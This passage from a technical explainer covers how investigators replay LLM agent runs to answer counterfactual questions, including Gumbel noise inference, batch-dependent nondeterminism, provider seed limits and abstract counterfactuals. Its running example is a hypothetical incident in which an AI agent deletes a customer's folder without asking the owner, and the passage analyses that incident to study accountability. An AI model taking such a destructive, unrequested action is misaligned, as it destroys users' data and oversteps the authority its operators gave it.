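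Inferred noise always reproduces the original text when the input is unchanged, because the method draws only numbers that produce that text. This is true even if the server used another sampling rule and never drew any Gumbel numbers. Reproducing the text therefore tests whether the investigators have the right program and the right records only when the noise was recorded.

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited an older model, GPT2-XL, with MEMIT, a technique that adjusts a model's weights to change a single fact. One version changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and another changed the koala's habitat from Australia to New Zealand. They gave the original model the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let it write up to 25 more tokens. They then inferred the noise and replayed it in the edited models.

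Few of these texts had anything to do with museums or koalas, so a precise edit should have left them almost unchanged, but the edit distance was 10 to 15 percent. The other techniques tested, such as steering the model's internal activity and training it to follow instructions, were less precise. Since the inferred noise would have reproduced every text exactly in the unedited model, the edits caused these differences. Some of the distance comes from early changes that altered everything after them.

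In a second test, Ravfogel and colleagues started from 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. In the edited model, 54.6 percent of the counterfactual sentences placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details often changed too. For example, a sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. The 54.6 percent figure probably understates how often the edited model would name Rome in new text, because choosing sentences that mention Paris also selects noise that favours Paris. In the same way, the deletion in the incident is evidence of noise that favoured deleting.

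Even so, inferred noise can give much more accurate counterfactuals than fresh noise. Farzaneh and colleagues tested this with their agent for configuring mobile networks. A detailed emulator stood in for the real network, so they could find the true counterfactual by rerunning it with the same seed. Their method infers the network's noise with a simpler simulator. Over 100 test cases, its average error for data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the whole system on the new request with fresh noise, even though that run used the detailed emulator.

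One can also infer noise for a text that no model wrote. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) do this with student writing, to show students an improved version of their own work. They infer noise that would have made a language model write the student's text, then replay it with a prompt that asks for a different score. On a set of school summaries, replaying the noise raised the similarity between rewrite and original from 0.31 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not help the rewrites reach the requested score, which took further training. With that training, replaying the noise still raised similarity, but only from 0.32 to 0.39.

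As McNichols and colleagues acknowledge, these counterfactuals are about the stand-in model, not about how the student writes. Their method also multiplies the noise by an adjustable factor, which they set to 0.1 for the summaries. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature to a tenth, so a replay with an unchanged prompt might not return the student's text. They also simplify the first step of hindsight sampling so that the winning sum never falls below the model's highest score. In the incident, this simplification would raise the probability that the agent still deletes only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.61. The reliance on a stand-in is more serious, because an investigator who lacked the agent's weights and inferred the noise with a similar public model would learn about the public model's noise rather than the agent's.

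### When an inserted word shifts the noise

Like hindsight sampling, the algorithm of Chatzi and colleagues assigns noise by position. It chooses the tenth token of the new response using the same random numbers that were used for the tenth token of the old one. This keeps the two responses similar only as long as corresponding tokens stay at the same positions.

Suppose the agent gives a brief reason before it acts. On the night of the incident it wrote "unused" and then "delete", so the second set of numbers determined the action. With the warning in its context, it writes "apparently unused" before acting, so the second set now determines the word "unused" and the third set determines the action. The second and third sets are independent, so the original deletion is no longer evidence about what the agent would have done with the warning. If the noise has to be inferred, the probability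 that it would still have deleted the folder drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the same as with fresh noise. If the operator recorded the noise, there is still a single answer, but it depends on the third set, which originally determined whatever followed "delete", perhaps the folder's name.

This shift comes from words that the model itself adds or drops after the edit. Deleting "trusty" from the captain's story did not cause it, because Chatzi and colleagues supplied the whole edited sentence, and their algorithm accepts supplied text of any length and still resumes from the next saved state.

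The replay is right about what this program would have done, because the server's generator would have used its third set of numbers for the third token. But the shift is a fault if the aim is to change the warning and keep the random numbers for each decision the same as in the original run.

Simulations have the same problem when a single generator supplies the numbers for every random event, as *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes. If a change to the simulation infects an extra person, that person's incubation period, recovery time and contacts all use up random numbers, and later events no longer get the ones they had in the baseline run. The paper's solution is event-keyed hashing, which computes each random number from a label for the event. An agent's sampler could similarly compute the noise for an action from a label such as "action at step 7". The choice of action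 would then get the same noise however many words came before it.

Another solution comes from de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, who wanted models to give similar answers to differently worded questions. They first prove a formula for how often the same Gumbel noise leads to the same choice. If the probabilities are p in one run and q in the other, both runs choose token k with probability

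p_k q_k / (p_k q_k + the sum over all other tokens i of max(p_i q_k, q_i p_k))

Adding this up over the three actions in the incident gives the 75 percent mentioned above. When the noise is misaligned, the runs agree only 32 percent of the time.

To make agreement less dependent on position, de Mijolla and colleagues attach the noise to tokens. Each token keeps its Gumbel number until the sampler chooses that token, then takes the next number from a list prepared in advance. The losing tokens' numbers need a correction before reuse, because a token that has just lost is likely to have a low number. In the race described earlier, token i finishes at time E_i / p_i. When the winner finishes at time t, the method subtracts p_i t from each loser's E_i. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the remainder is again an ordinary exponential number.

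With the stored noise used earlier, deleting wins at time 1.81 and the number for asking falls from 0.607 to 0.245. A smaller number means an earlier finish, so a token that nearly won has a good chance of winning soon afterwards. If an extra word delays "unused" by one place, "unused" is therefore likely to come next. De Mijolla and colleagues prove that this recycling does not change the probability of any individual response.

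A test of the method used 300 questions, each paired with a reworded version, and measured how similar in meaning the two answers were. Higher scores mean more similar answers.

| Model | Fresh noise | Same noise by position | Recycled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 86.3 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3 Base | 71.2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

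Most of the improvement comes from sharing the noise at all. Recycling adds more than three points for the Llama 3 base model, but for the two models trained as assistants it adds less than one point, not much more than the statistical error.

Event labels and recycling cannot repair the replay of an agent that used ordinary noise indexed by token position, because they define different samplers from the one the agent used. An operator would have to install them before an incident. Pona and colleagues avoid having to align tokens by comparing actions at a more general level.

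### Changing the model and keeping the noise

Investigators might also ask whether a newer version of the agent would have deleted the folder. To test this, they would replace the model and keep the input and the noise the same. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) propose comparing models this way so that differences in the noise don't favor any of them.

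Reusing the noise mainly reduces the number of runs a comparison needs. Suppose an operator wants to estimate how much the warning in the incident reduces the deletion rate, and the true rate is 0.5 without the warning and 0.3 with it. Each pair of runs gives a difference of 1, 0 or −1. With separate noise, the variance of this difference is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.46. With the same Gumbel noise, the warning prevents a deletion on 20 percent of draws and never causes one, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The operator therefore needs about 65 percent fewer pairs for the same precision.

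Corvelo Benz and colleagues found savings of this size on real models. When they compared two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice computer science questions, sharing the noise reduced the number of samples needed by 40 percent. The saving reached 75 percent for more similar models and nearly disappeared for very different ones. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, reports the same condition for economic simulations with many agents, where using the same seeds helps only if the paired results tend to rise and fall together.

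Sharing noise does not change a model's average score, but it can change a ranking based on which of two answers a judge prefers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions, each with one better and one worse answer:

| Model | Better answer, question 1 | Better answer, question 2 | Average win rate, separate noise | Average win rate, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
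| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

With separate noise, model 3 comes first and model 1 last. With the same noise, a model can beat another on a question only if it is more likely to give the better answer, and model 1 comes first. The second ranking looks more sensible in this example because model 1 gives the better answer most often overall. Sharing noise also changed the ranking in practice, when GPT-4o judged the answers of six models to 500 questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first with a compressed copy of itself under separate noise, but was alone in first under shared noise.

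All these comparisons require the models to have the same vocabulary, since each Gumbel number belongs to a particular token. If the newer version of the agent divides text into different tokens, the old noise has no numbers for them. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models to write one character at a time, but current methods rely on approximations that might change how the models compare.

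## What an exact replay requires

The re-runs in the storage incident have so far started from the right probabilities and the right random numbers. Real investigators would have to check this, most naturally by re-running the agent with nothing changed. If the re-run reproduces every recorded output, it is an exact replay, and the investigators can then add the warning and attribute any difference to the warning. If the agent archives the folder even without the warning, the re-run differs from the original in some way the investigators have missed.

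### What has to stay the same

Hydari and Iqbal's tutorial sorts the sources of variation in an agent's behaviour into layers, from the token draw out to the tools, and describes how far an operator can replay each layer. A similar list for the incident has seven items:

| What must stay the same | What goes wrong in the incident otherwise |
|---|---|
| Weights and model version | A newer model has different probabilities, so the re-run is about a different agent |
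| The full context | If the investigators rebuild the input with the repaired software, the "unchanged" run already contains the warning |
| Decoding settings | Halving the temperature raises the probability of deleting from 0.5 to 0.66 |
| Generator state | With fresh random numbers, the agent deletes the folder in only half of the re-runs |
| Numerical environment (chips, number format, software, batch size) | Rounding shifts the probabilities slightly, which can change a token |
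| Tool results | A new listing of the storage no longer contains the folder |
| State of the surrounding software | A login has expired, so the agent reads an error message instead of a list of files |

The context is easy to lose because the agent's software builds a new one for each call from instructions, memory, retrieved documents and tool results. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend freezing the assembled text and not just the parts it was built from. Timing can also affect the context. Since October 30, 2026, OpenAI's Agents API has by default compressed long contexts in the background while the agent works, and developers can have it insert reminders of the current time.

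A seed covers only the generator state. On a shared server, that is often not enough to get the same text twice.

### Rounding and batch size

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them one after another, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds them in pairs, the pairs come to 100 and 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A language model keeps more digits, but it does billions of such additions for every token, and their order can still change the result.

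The same request can produce different outputs because the results of a model's operations depend on the batch, which is the set of requests that the server processes together. Many engineers instead blamed graphics chips, whose many cores can finish in an unpredictable order, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time, and the operations a model uses to produce text do not depend on which core finishes first. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the batch's effect. With a single request, the chip splits a sum of four numbers into two pairs to keep two of its processors busy. With four requests, each processor has enough work to add up whole rows, one number after another.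 This is the same difference in order that gave 101 and 100 above.

The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same outputs. But a customer controls only their own request, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the model always took the most probable token. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the researchers replaced the model's arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size,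 all 1,000 answers were the same.

A single changed token usually makes the rest of a text diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. After the first difference, however, most answers matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

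Rounding is more likely to change a choice when the top two options have close scores. With the Gumbel numbers stored from the incident, deleting scored 0.52 higher than asking, the second-place option. Rounding errors are normally far smaller than that, so a different batch would not have changed the action. But a real response contains many choices, and some of them are close. If rounding had a one in 1,000 chance of changing each token, a 500-token response would have a 39 percent chance of at least one change.

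More precise arithmetic makes such changes rarer. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, developed a method that stores the weights as 16-bit numbers but does all the calculations in 32-bit. Zhao and colleagues say this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Batch dependence can also affect image generation. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six image-generating models. Repeating a run exactly, including the rest of the batch, always produced a bit-identical image. But for one model, none of the 100 images made in a batch matched the image made from the same prompt alone. Batching did not affect another model at two of its three precision settings. Switching to a different type of graphics chip could change a model's images about as much as batching did.

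### Strangers' requests as noise

In the equation for the agent's action, U_A stood for the random numbers used by the sampler. On a shared server, U_A must also include the batch, because the batch can affect which token the agent picks and no other variable in the model determines the batch. The agent's action on the night of the incident may therefore have depended on how many other people were using the server.

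An operator could record this part of the noise. Most of the routines involved are position-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch and whatever the other requests contain, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. An investigator could therefore fill the other places with dummy text, without seeing anyone else's data. Zhao and colleagues list two exceptions, which are a common way of adding up results across several chips and a technique that splits long contexts into parts. For these, the investigator would also need to know the request's position or the lengths of its neighbours. The operator would have to log all of this information for every token.

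The alternative is to make each response independent of the batch it is processed in, as Thinking Machines Lab's replacement routines do. This property, called batch invariance, slows generation because the chip can no longer use the fastest method for each batch size. In the lab's test, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds on standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

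LMSYS built the same idea into SGLang's deterministic mode. In the normal mode, 50 trials of one prompt at different batch sizes produced three or four distinct outputs, depending on which of three attention programs the server used. A prompt that used the first 2,048 tokens of a long text produced 10 to 18 distinct outputs. In deterministic mode, every test produced only one. The average slowdown was 34 percent with two of the attention programs and somewhat more with the third. When LMSYS released the mode in September 2025, it recommended the mode mainly for debugging. The mode did not yet support the mixture-of-experts design, which many of the largest models use.

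### Cheaper ways to the same output

Batch-invariant routines slow down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues served 11 requests at once with SGLang at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the speed of the whole batch fell to 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens in the ordinary, fast way and then checks them. The check runs the same model over a fixed number of recent tokens at a time, so the batch shape and the order of additions are always the same. If the check gives a different token, the system keeps the text before that token, uses the check's token and generates the rest again. It also replaces the model's stored intermediate results with those from the check, since small errors in them could change later tokens. Only requests marked as deterministic are checked, and in the test with 11 requests the server still produced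 911 tokens per second.

LLM-42's overhead grows with the number of marked requests and also depends on the window size. Small windows take more checking time per token, but large ones make the server regenerate more text after a mismatch. In one test, the server regenerated about 7 percent of tokens with a 32-token window and 46 percent with a 256-token window. Checking small windows from several requests together kept this share below 11 percent in all the workloads tested, even when every request was deterministic. In that case, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, where it was 6 percent slower.

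Zhao and colleagues' CoRun system keeps the shape of the batch constant instead. It processes each prompt on its own, then uses dummy entries to pad every later step to a fixed size, which was 256 requests in their experiments. It also ties the random numbers to each request rather than to its place in the batch, so they don't change when another request leaves. It produced between 15 and 324 percent more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

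CoRun works best on a busy server. In one test, 256 requests arrived at once, and the server processed prompts one at a time for the first 30 seconds before generating anything further. With a single active request, most of the computation goes into padding, and CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the fixed size exceeded 64.

Zhao and colleagues prove that CoRun's output does not depend on the other requests, as long as the weights, hardware, software and division of the model between chips stay the same. Their experimental check compared 32 prompts per model, alone and in a batch, for only up to eight tokens, whereas the Feynman answers first diverged at token 103. But the check also required the log probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which would reveal many rounding differences before they changed any text.

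None of these systems can recover a run made without them. If the operator switches on batch-invariant routines after the incident, the re-run will give the same answer every time, but it may add numbers in a different order from the one the server used that night. In the Feynman test, the ordinary server produced 80 different texts, while the model with batch-invariant routines produced only one.

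### What hosted providers offer

Many companies run agents on a model hosted by an outside provider. They can save the context they sent and the text they received, but they depend on the provider for everything else an exact replay requires.

Several providers accept a seed, but none of those described here guarantees that it will reproduce the same output. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, lists the seed as a beta feature that works only on a best-effort basis. Responses can include a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. If the code changes, the same seed may give a different result, and customers can't use the code to return to the earlier configuration. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* says the seed is already deprecated.

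Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, gives the same warning and adds that longer responses are generally less reproducible. The AI company Cohere says that updates to a model may invalidate a seed. The documentation for LangChain, a software library, also describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for autumn 2026 list several changes that affect replay:

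- Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set the temperature or the top-k and top-p filters, so a customer may be unable to choose the decoding settings.
- By default, its responses leave out the text of the model's reasoning, and a customer who asks for that text gets a summary. An investigator with only the customer's records therefore cannot check whether a re-run reproduces every token.
- Claude Fable 5.2 refuses a request that changes an earlier part of the conversation and then sends back reasoning from a later turn. Investigators could not insert the warning, keep the agent's later reasoning and re-run only the last step. They could still insert it and regenerate everything after it.
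- Reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, which makes an independent replay harder.
- Text from three older Claude models now carries a watermark. If the watermark replaces the sampler's random numbers with keyed ones, as in the common design, a replay would also need Anthropic's key.

Providers also retire old models. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on November 30. A customer whose agent used that model had two months to re-run the agent through that API. The provider may keep the weights for longer, but then only the provider can run the replay.

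In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested replay on a hosted model by resending three byte-identical requests with the same seed at temperature 1. None of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted test was very small, and the responses contained no system fingerprint, so the service may have ignored the seed.

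### A snapshot without its random stream

The software around an agent can generate its own random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied this in a test environment where tools fail at random, either 5 or 20 percent of the time. A fixed script, rather than a language model, chose the actions and repeated any that failed, so only the environment could cause differences between runs.

They took snapshots of the environment at 24 points and confirmed that the restored copies matched the saved state. They then ran the script to the end from five copies of each snapshot, all with the original run's seed. The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points. But they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20 percent of the time, about as often as they would have with unrelated random numbers.

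The copies had the right seed, but the snapshot did not record how many numbers in the random stream the original run had already used. Each copy started again from the beginning of the stream, so all five had the same tool failures, which differed from those in the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position in the stream and restored it, every copy matched the original at both failure rates. Rebuilding the state by repeating all the earlier actions from the start also worked, because this used up the same numbers.

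The experiment shows that a replay has to be compared with the original record, because repeated restorations of the storage system can all give the same result and still differ from the original run. Comparing only final results is too weak a test. The script always succeeded in the end, so the final grade was the same in every run, including those with the wrong tool failures. A language-model agent might react differently to a failure instead of trying again, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

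### Replaying 71 failed runs

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, looked for similar problems in existing records from AppWorld, a test environment in which an agent writes code to use simulated apps for email, music, payments and so on. They re-executed the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147 runs by a GPT-4o agent. They counted a replay as successful if two separate attempts both reproduced the printed outputs, the database changes and the automatic grader's verdict.

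With the settings declared in the archive, including the seed, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator to that seed before each interaction, 68 passed. Of the other three, two differed only in the wording of an error message and one ran out of time.

Logins explain most of the gap. Each login creates a token, a digital pass for later requests, with a partly random expiry time. All 41 runs with at most one login passed under both methods. Of the 30 runs with two or more logins, one passed with the declared settings and 27 passed after the resets. The resets are a guess about how the original software behaved. They fit the records well, but Liu and Lu do not claim to have identified the original procedure.

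The size of the gap depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed outputs, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The looser standards are reasonable for code that is already written, since it runs the same way whatever the login tokens look like. They are riskier for a live agent, which reads the printed outputs and may respond to them.

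Even the strictest standard can miss differences that affect later behavior. For one run, both methods passed every check and left the databases with the same contents, but the random number generator was in a different state. Liu and Lu then had both copies request a password reset. The printed responses were identical, but the reset codes stored in the databases differed. This difference disappeared after they gave both generators the same seed. In another test on the same run, one copy had 20 different login tokens and the other had used the same token throughout. After logging out cancelled the current token, the first copy still accepted a request with an older token, which added one row to its playlist data. The second copy rejected the request because its older token was the same one that had just been cancelled.

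This matters for counterfactuals because they involve actions the agent did not take in the original run. If the agent in the incident had asked the owner or archived the folder, it would have used parts of the software that the deletion did not use. An unchanged re-run does not test those parts, even if it matches every recorded output.

### Matching step by step or only in distribution

A re-run can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the original text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish exact replay, in which two continuations with the same random numbers are identical at every step, from a weaker kind of agreement, in which continuations with fresh random numbers have the same distribution. They argue that anyone who explains an agent's failure by replaying it should state which kind of agreement the explanation needs and report how closely the replay achieved it.

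Distributional agreement is enough to test whether the warning makes deletion less common. The operator runs the agent 100 times without the warning and 100 times with it, and expects about 50 deletions in the first group and 30 in the second. The difference of 20 percentage points is about three times its standard error. Rounding errors and other users' requests matter little as long as they affect both groups alike, so even a hosted model is adequate if the provider has not changed it.

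It is harder to confirm that these re-runs behave like the agent that caused the incident. One recorded deletion is weak evidence, because an agent that deletes 30 percent of the time could have produced it, and so could agents with many other deletion rates. The operator needs a set of earlier runs for comparison and should decide beforehand how large a difference in deletion frequency would count as a failure.

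Investigators need an exact replay to find out what the agent would have done that night with the warning. The earlier calculation from the stored Gumbel numbers gave a single answer, that the agent would have asked the owner, but investigators can rely on it only if the same records also reproduce the original run. Asking scored 0.68 higher than deleting, again too large a gap for rounding to matter. If the gap had been tiny, the answer could have changed with the batch size, and investigators would have had to specify the batch too before answering.

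## Whether the same choice means the same tokens

An exact replay produces tokens, but the investigators want to know about an action, namely whether the agent would still have deleted the folder. The action is usually easy to identify from the replayed text. The harder problem is that the stored noise is tied to tokens, and the same token can have different meanings in the original and changed contexts.

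### The bear and the lion

Pona and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text adventure. An agent meets a bear in the woods and can write "1" to face it, "2" to hide or "3" to run away. It writes "2". The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where "2" means facing the lion and "1" and "3" are cautious options. Under the Gumbel-max rule, writing "2" is evidence that the random number for "2" was high. The replay reuses that number, so an agent that hid from the bear becomes more likely to face the lion than it would be in a fresh run.

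Free text has a related problem. In another of their examples, a model writes a short biography of a reporter from New Jersey. The researchers then alter the model's internal activity so that it writes about women instead of men, and replay the token noise. In the new text, the subject has a law degree, and a classifier labels her an attorney instead of a journalist, although she is also the managing editor of a column. The noise favours particular words at particular positions, which does little to preserve the person's profession.

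### Moving the noise up a level

Their method, called abstract counterfactuals, adds a variable that describes the action in its context, such as "cautious" or "bold":

description = f_Y(action, state, description noise)

It then works in four steps:

1. Describe the observed action. Hiding from the bear is cautious.
2. Infer the description noise from that description alone, ignoring which token the agent wrote.
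3. Use this noise in the new situation to get a probability for each description.
4. Divide each description's probability among the actions that fit it, in proportion to how often the agent takes them in fresh runs.

Suppose that in fresh runs with the lion, the agent chooses options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that step 3 raises the probability of caution from 0.5 to 0.8. Step 4 then gives 0.32 to option 1 and 0.48 to option 3, which leaves 0.2 for option 2, facing the lion. The method needs only samples from the model and a way to classify them, so it also works on a hosted model whose weights and random numbers are secret.

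Pona and colleagues prove that the method is consistent with fresh runs. Averaging the counterfactual probabilities over all values of the description noise, weighted by how likely each value is, gives the interventional distribution. This holds because the averaging gives each description its ordinary probability in the new situation, and dividing that probability among the actions gives each action its ordinary probability. A method that failed this test would be wrong about some individual cases, but passing it proves little, since the result holds for any choice of descriptions.

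The paper does not specify the function f_Y, which matters when the state and action fully determine the description. The description noise then has no effect, so observing the description gives no information about the noise, and the formulas return the fresh-run probabilities. Yet the paper reports a shift towards the observed description in a test that uses such descriptions. That test presumably used a different rule, in which the noise selects a description directly from the descriptions' total probabilities.

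### Three tests

The test with fixed descriptions used the small model OLMo-1B and MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for unethical behaviour. In one scene, the agent chose option 0, which caused physical harm. When this choice was carried over to another scene, the abstract method raised the probability of the options that caused harm there, while the token-level method raised the probability of option 0 regardless of what that option did. Pona and colleagues present these scenes only as illustrations.

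The second scene also had an extra option, 3. The token-level method had no noise for this option, so the researchers set its noise to zero. A server that samples from its whole vocabulary would not have this problem, because it draws a noise value for every token, including "3".

The other two tests measured how often the description stayed the same after a change. For 250 biographies, the researchers steered GPT2-XL from writing about men to writing about women. For Reddit comments, they replaced the last token of the prompt and had GPT2-XL or Llama 3.2 1B continue. The descriptions were professions or emotions assigned by a trained classifier, or topics that another language model found in the texts.

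| Test | Most likely description changed: abstract method | Same, token-level method | Observed description became more likely than in fresh runs: abstract method | Same, token-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, professions | 4% | 40% | 98% | 59% |
| Biographies, found topics | 12% | 38% | 98% | 73% |
| Reddit, emotions, GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% | 96% | 68% |
| Reddit, emotions, Llama | 5% | 37% | 97% | 67% |
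| Reddit, found topics, GPT2-XL | 27% | 54% | 87% | 48% |
| Reddit, found topics, Llama | 41% | 67% | 75% | 47% |

The abstract method scores best in every comparison, but both measures give higher scores for keeping the description, which is what the method is designed to do. Neither measure compares the result with a known true counterfactual. If a deployed model had written these biographies with a token-level sampler, and the inferred noise was typical of the real noise, then the profession really would have changed in about 40 percent of them.

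### What the machine would have done

The agent in the storage incident has a token-level sampler, so only the token noise and the batch can make two runs with the same context end differently. Nothing in the machine corresponds to a cautious or reckless mood that night that would have persisted if the warning had been there. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that their method overrides the token-level mechanism and infers "group-conditional outcomes rather than individual ones". The method predicts what someone with the observed disposition would do. This is reasonable when a language model stands in for a person, as in a simulated population, because the person has no token sampler.

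The answer also depends on how one describes the disposition. Investigators could describe the agent's deletion of the folder as destroying data, rather than asking or archiving. The warning lowers the probability of destroying data from 0.5 to 0.3. If the only two descriptions are destroying data and not destroying it, counterfactual stability implies a unique probability of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 that the agent would still have destroyed the data with the warning.

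They could equally say that the agent acted without asking, which also covers archiving. The warning lowers the probability of acting without asking from 0.8 to 0.6, so the agent would still have done so with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Archiving and deleting are equally likely with the warning, so each has half of this probability, or 0.375.

Both descriptions are true of what the agent did, and both satisfy the consistency result. The counterfactual is ambiguous between them, just as it was ambiguous between sampling rules when nobody knew the rule. An engineer can look up the sampling rule, but no record of the run could show which description is right.

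The contrast is sharper if the agent answers with the number of an option and the software that adds the warning also reverses the menu. Without the warning, 1 means ask, 2 means archive and 3 means delete. With it, 1 means delete, 2 still means archive and 3 means ask. Suppose the order of the options doesn't affect how often the agent takes each action.

On the night of the incident, the agent wrote "3". The changes lower the probability of "3" from 0.5 to 0.4. If nobody recorded the noise, the Gumbel-max rule gives a probability of 0.8 that the agent would still have written "3", which would have meant asking the owner.

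| What carries over from the original run | Delete | Archive | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token noise, same menu | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Token noise, reversed menu | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| "Destroyed data", either menu | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| "Acted without asking", either menu | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (fresh runs), either menu | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Reusing the recorded noise gives yet another answer. The stored Gumbel numbers of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 belong to the tokens "1", "2" and "3". With the reversed menu, the sums are −0.70 for deleting, −1.40 for archiving and −0.82 for asking, so the agent deletes the folder, whereas with the original order and the same numbers it asked the owner.

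If delivering the warning would have reversed the menu, then this program would have deleted the customer's data, even though it seems perverse that menu order should decide this. Investigators who want to know the effect of the warning's text alone can add the warning and keep the old menu. In that token-level replay, the agent asks the owner, and the investigators don't need an abstract description.

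An operator can avoid most of this problem by giving tokens fixed meanings. Farzaneh and colleagues' network agent has to write its actions in a strict format, with named fields for settings such as the scheduler and the traffic load. If the storage agent had to write "delete" or "archive" instead of a number, reordering the menu would not assign the noise for "delete" to a different action.

### Many fresh runs

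A third option is to carry nothing over from the original run and report how often the agent takes each action in fresh runs with the warning, as in the last row of the table. The operator still has to classify each response, but different categories don't produce conflicting results. If archiving and deleting are grouped as acting without asking, the rate for the group is 60 percent and the rate for deleting is still 30 percent.

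In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) argues that this distribution is the counterfactual. Beckers treats each token as a genuinely random draw given all the text before it. That text always includes the prompt, so changing the prompt puts every draw in a situation that did not occur in the original run. The original response therefore provides no evidence about those draws. The argument depends on treating the draws as genuinely random, although a computer produces them from a seed.

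Beckers regards counterfactual stability as a bias that researchers may add when they want answers close to the original. To add it, they exclude the outcomes it rules out and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the incident, stability rules out nothing after a deletion, so the agent would still have deleted with probability 0.3, not the 0.6 that Gumbel-max gives. But if the agent had originally asked or archived, stability would rule out deletion. Averaged over all three original choices, the probability of deletion is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, although the agent with the warning deletes 30 percent of the time. This version of stability thus fails the consistency test that abstract counterfactuals pass and that Beckers' unbiased version passes trivially.

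Fresh runs with the warning in place show how often the agent would make such deletions. This helps an operator decide how urgent the repair is, but it does not establish what the agent would have done for this customer.

### Resampling a step of the reasoning

Researchers also use fresh runs to find which steps in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to 10 hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They then compared the two distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The average solution had 144 sentences, so analysing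 a single solution takes thousands of continuations.

The replacement sentence often meant the same as the original, so the researchers kept only replacements that scored below the median on a similarity measure. They therefore still had to choose a description, by deciding what counts as a different sentence. With this filter, sentences in which the model made plans or reconsidered earlier steps had more influence than calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first, which led to the correct answer, 19. An older test, which involves interrupting the model and requiring an immediate answer, does not detect the importance of that sentence because the calculation comes later.

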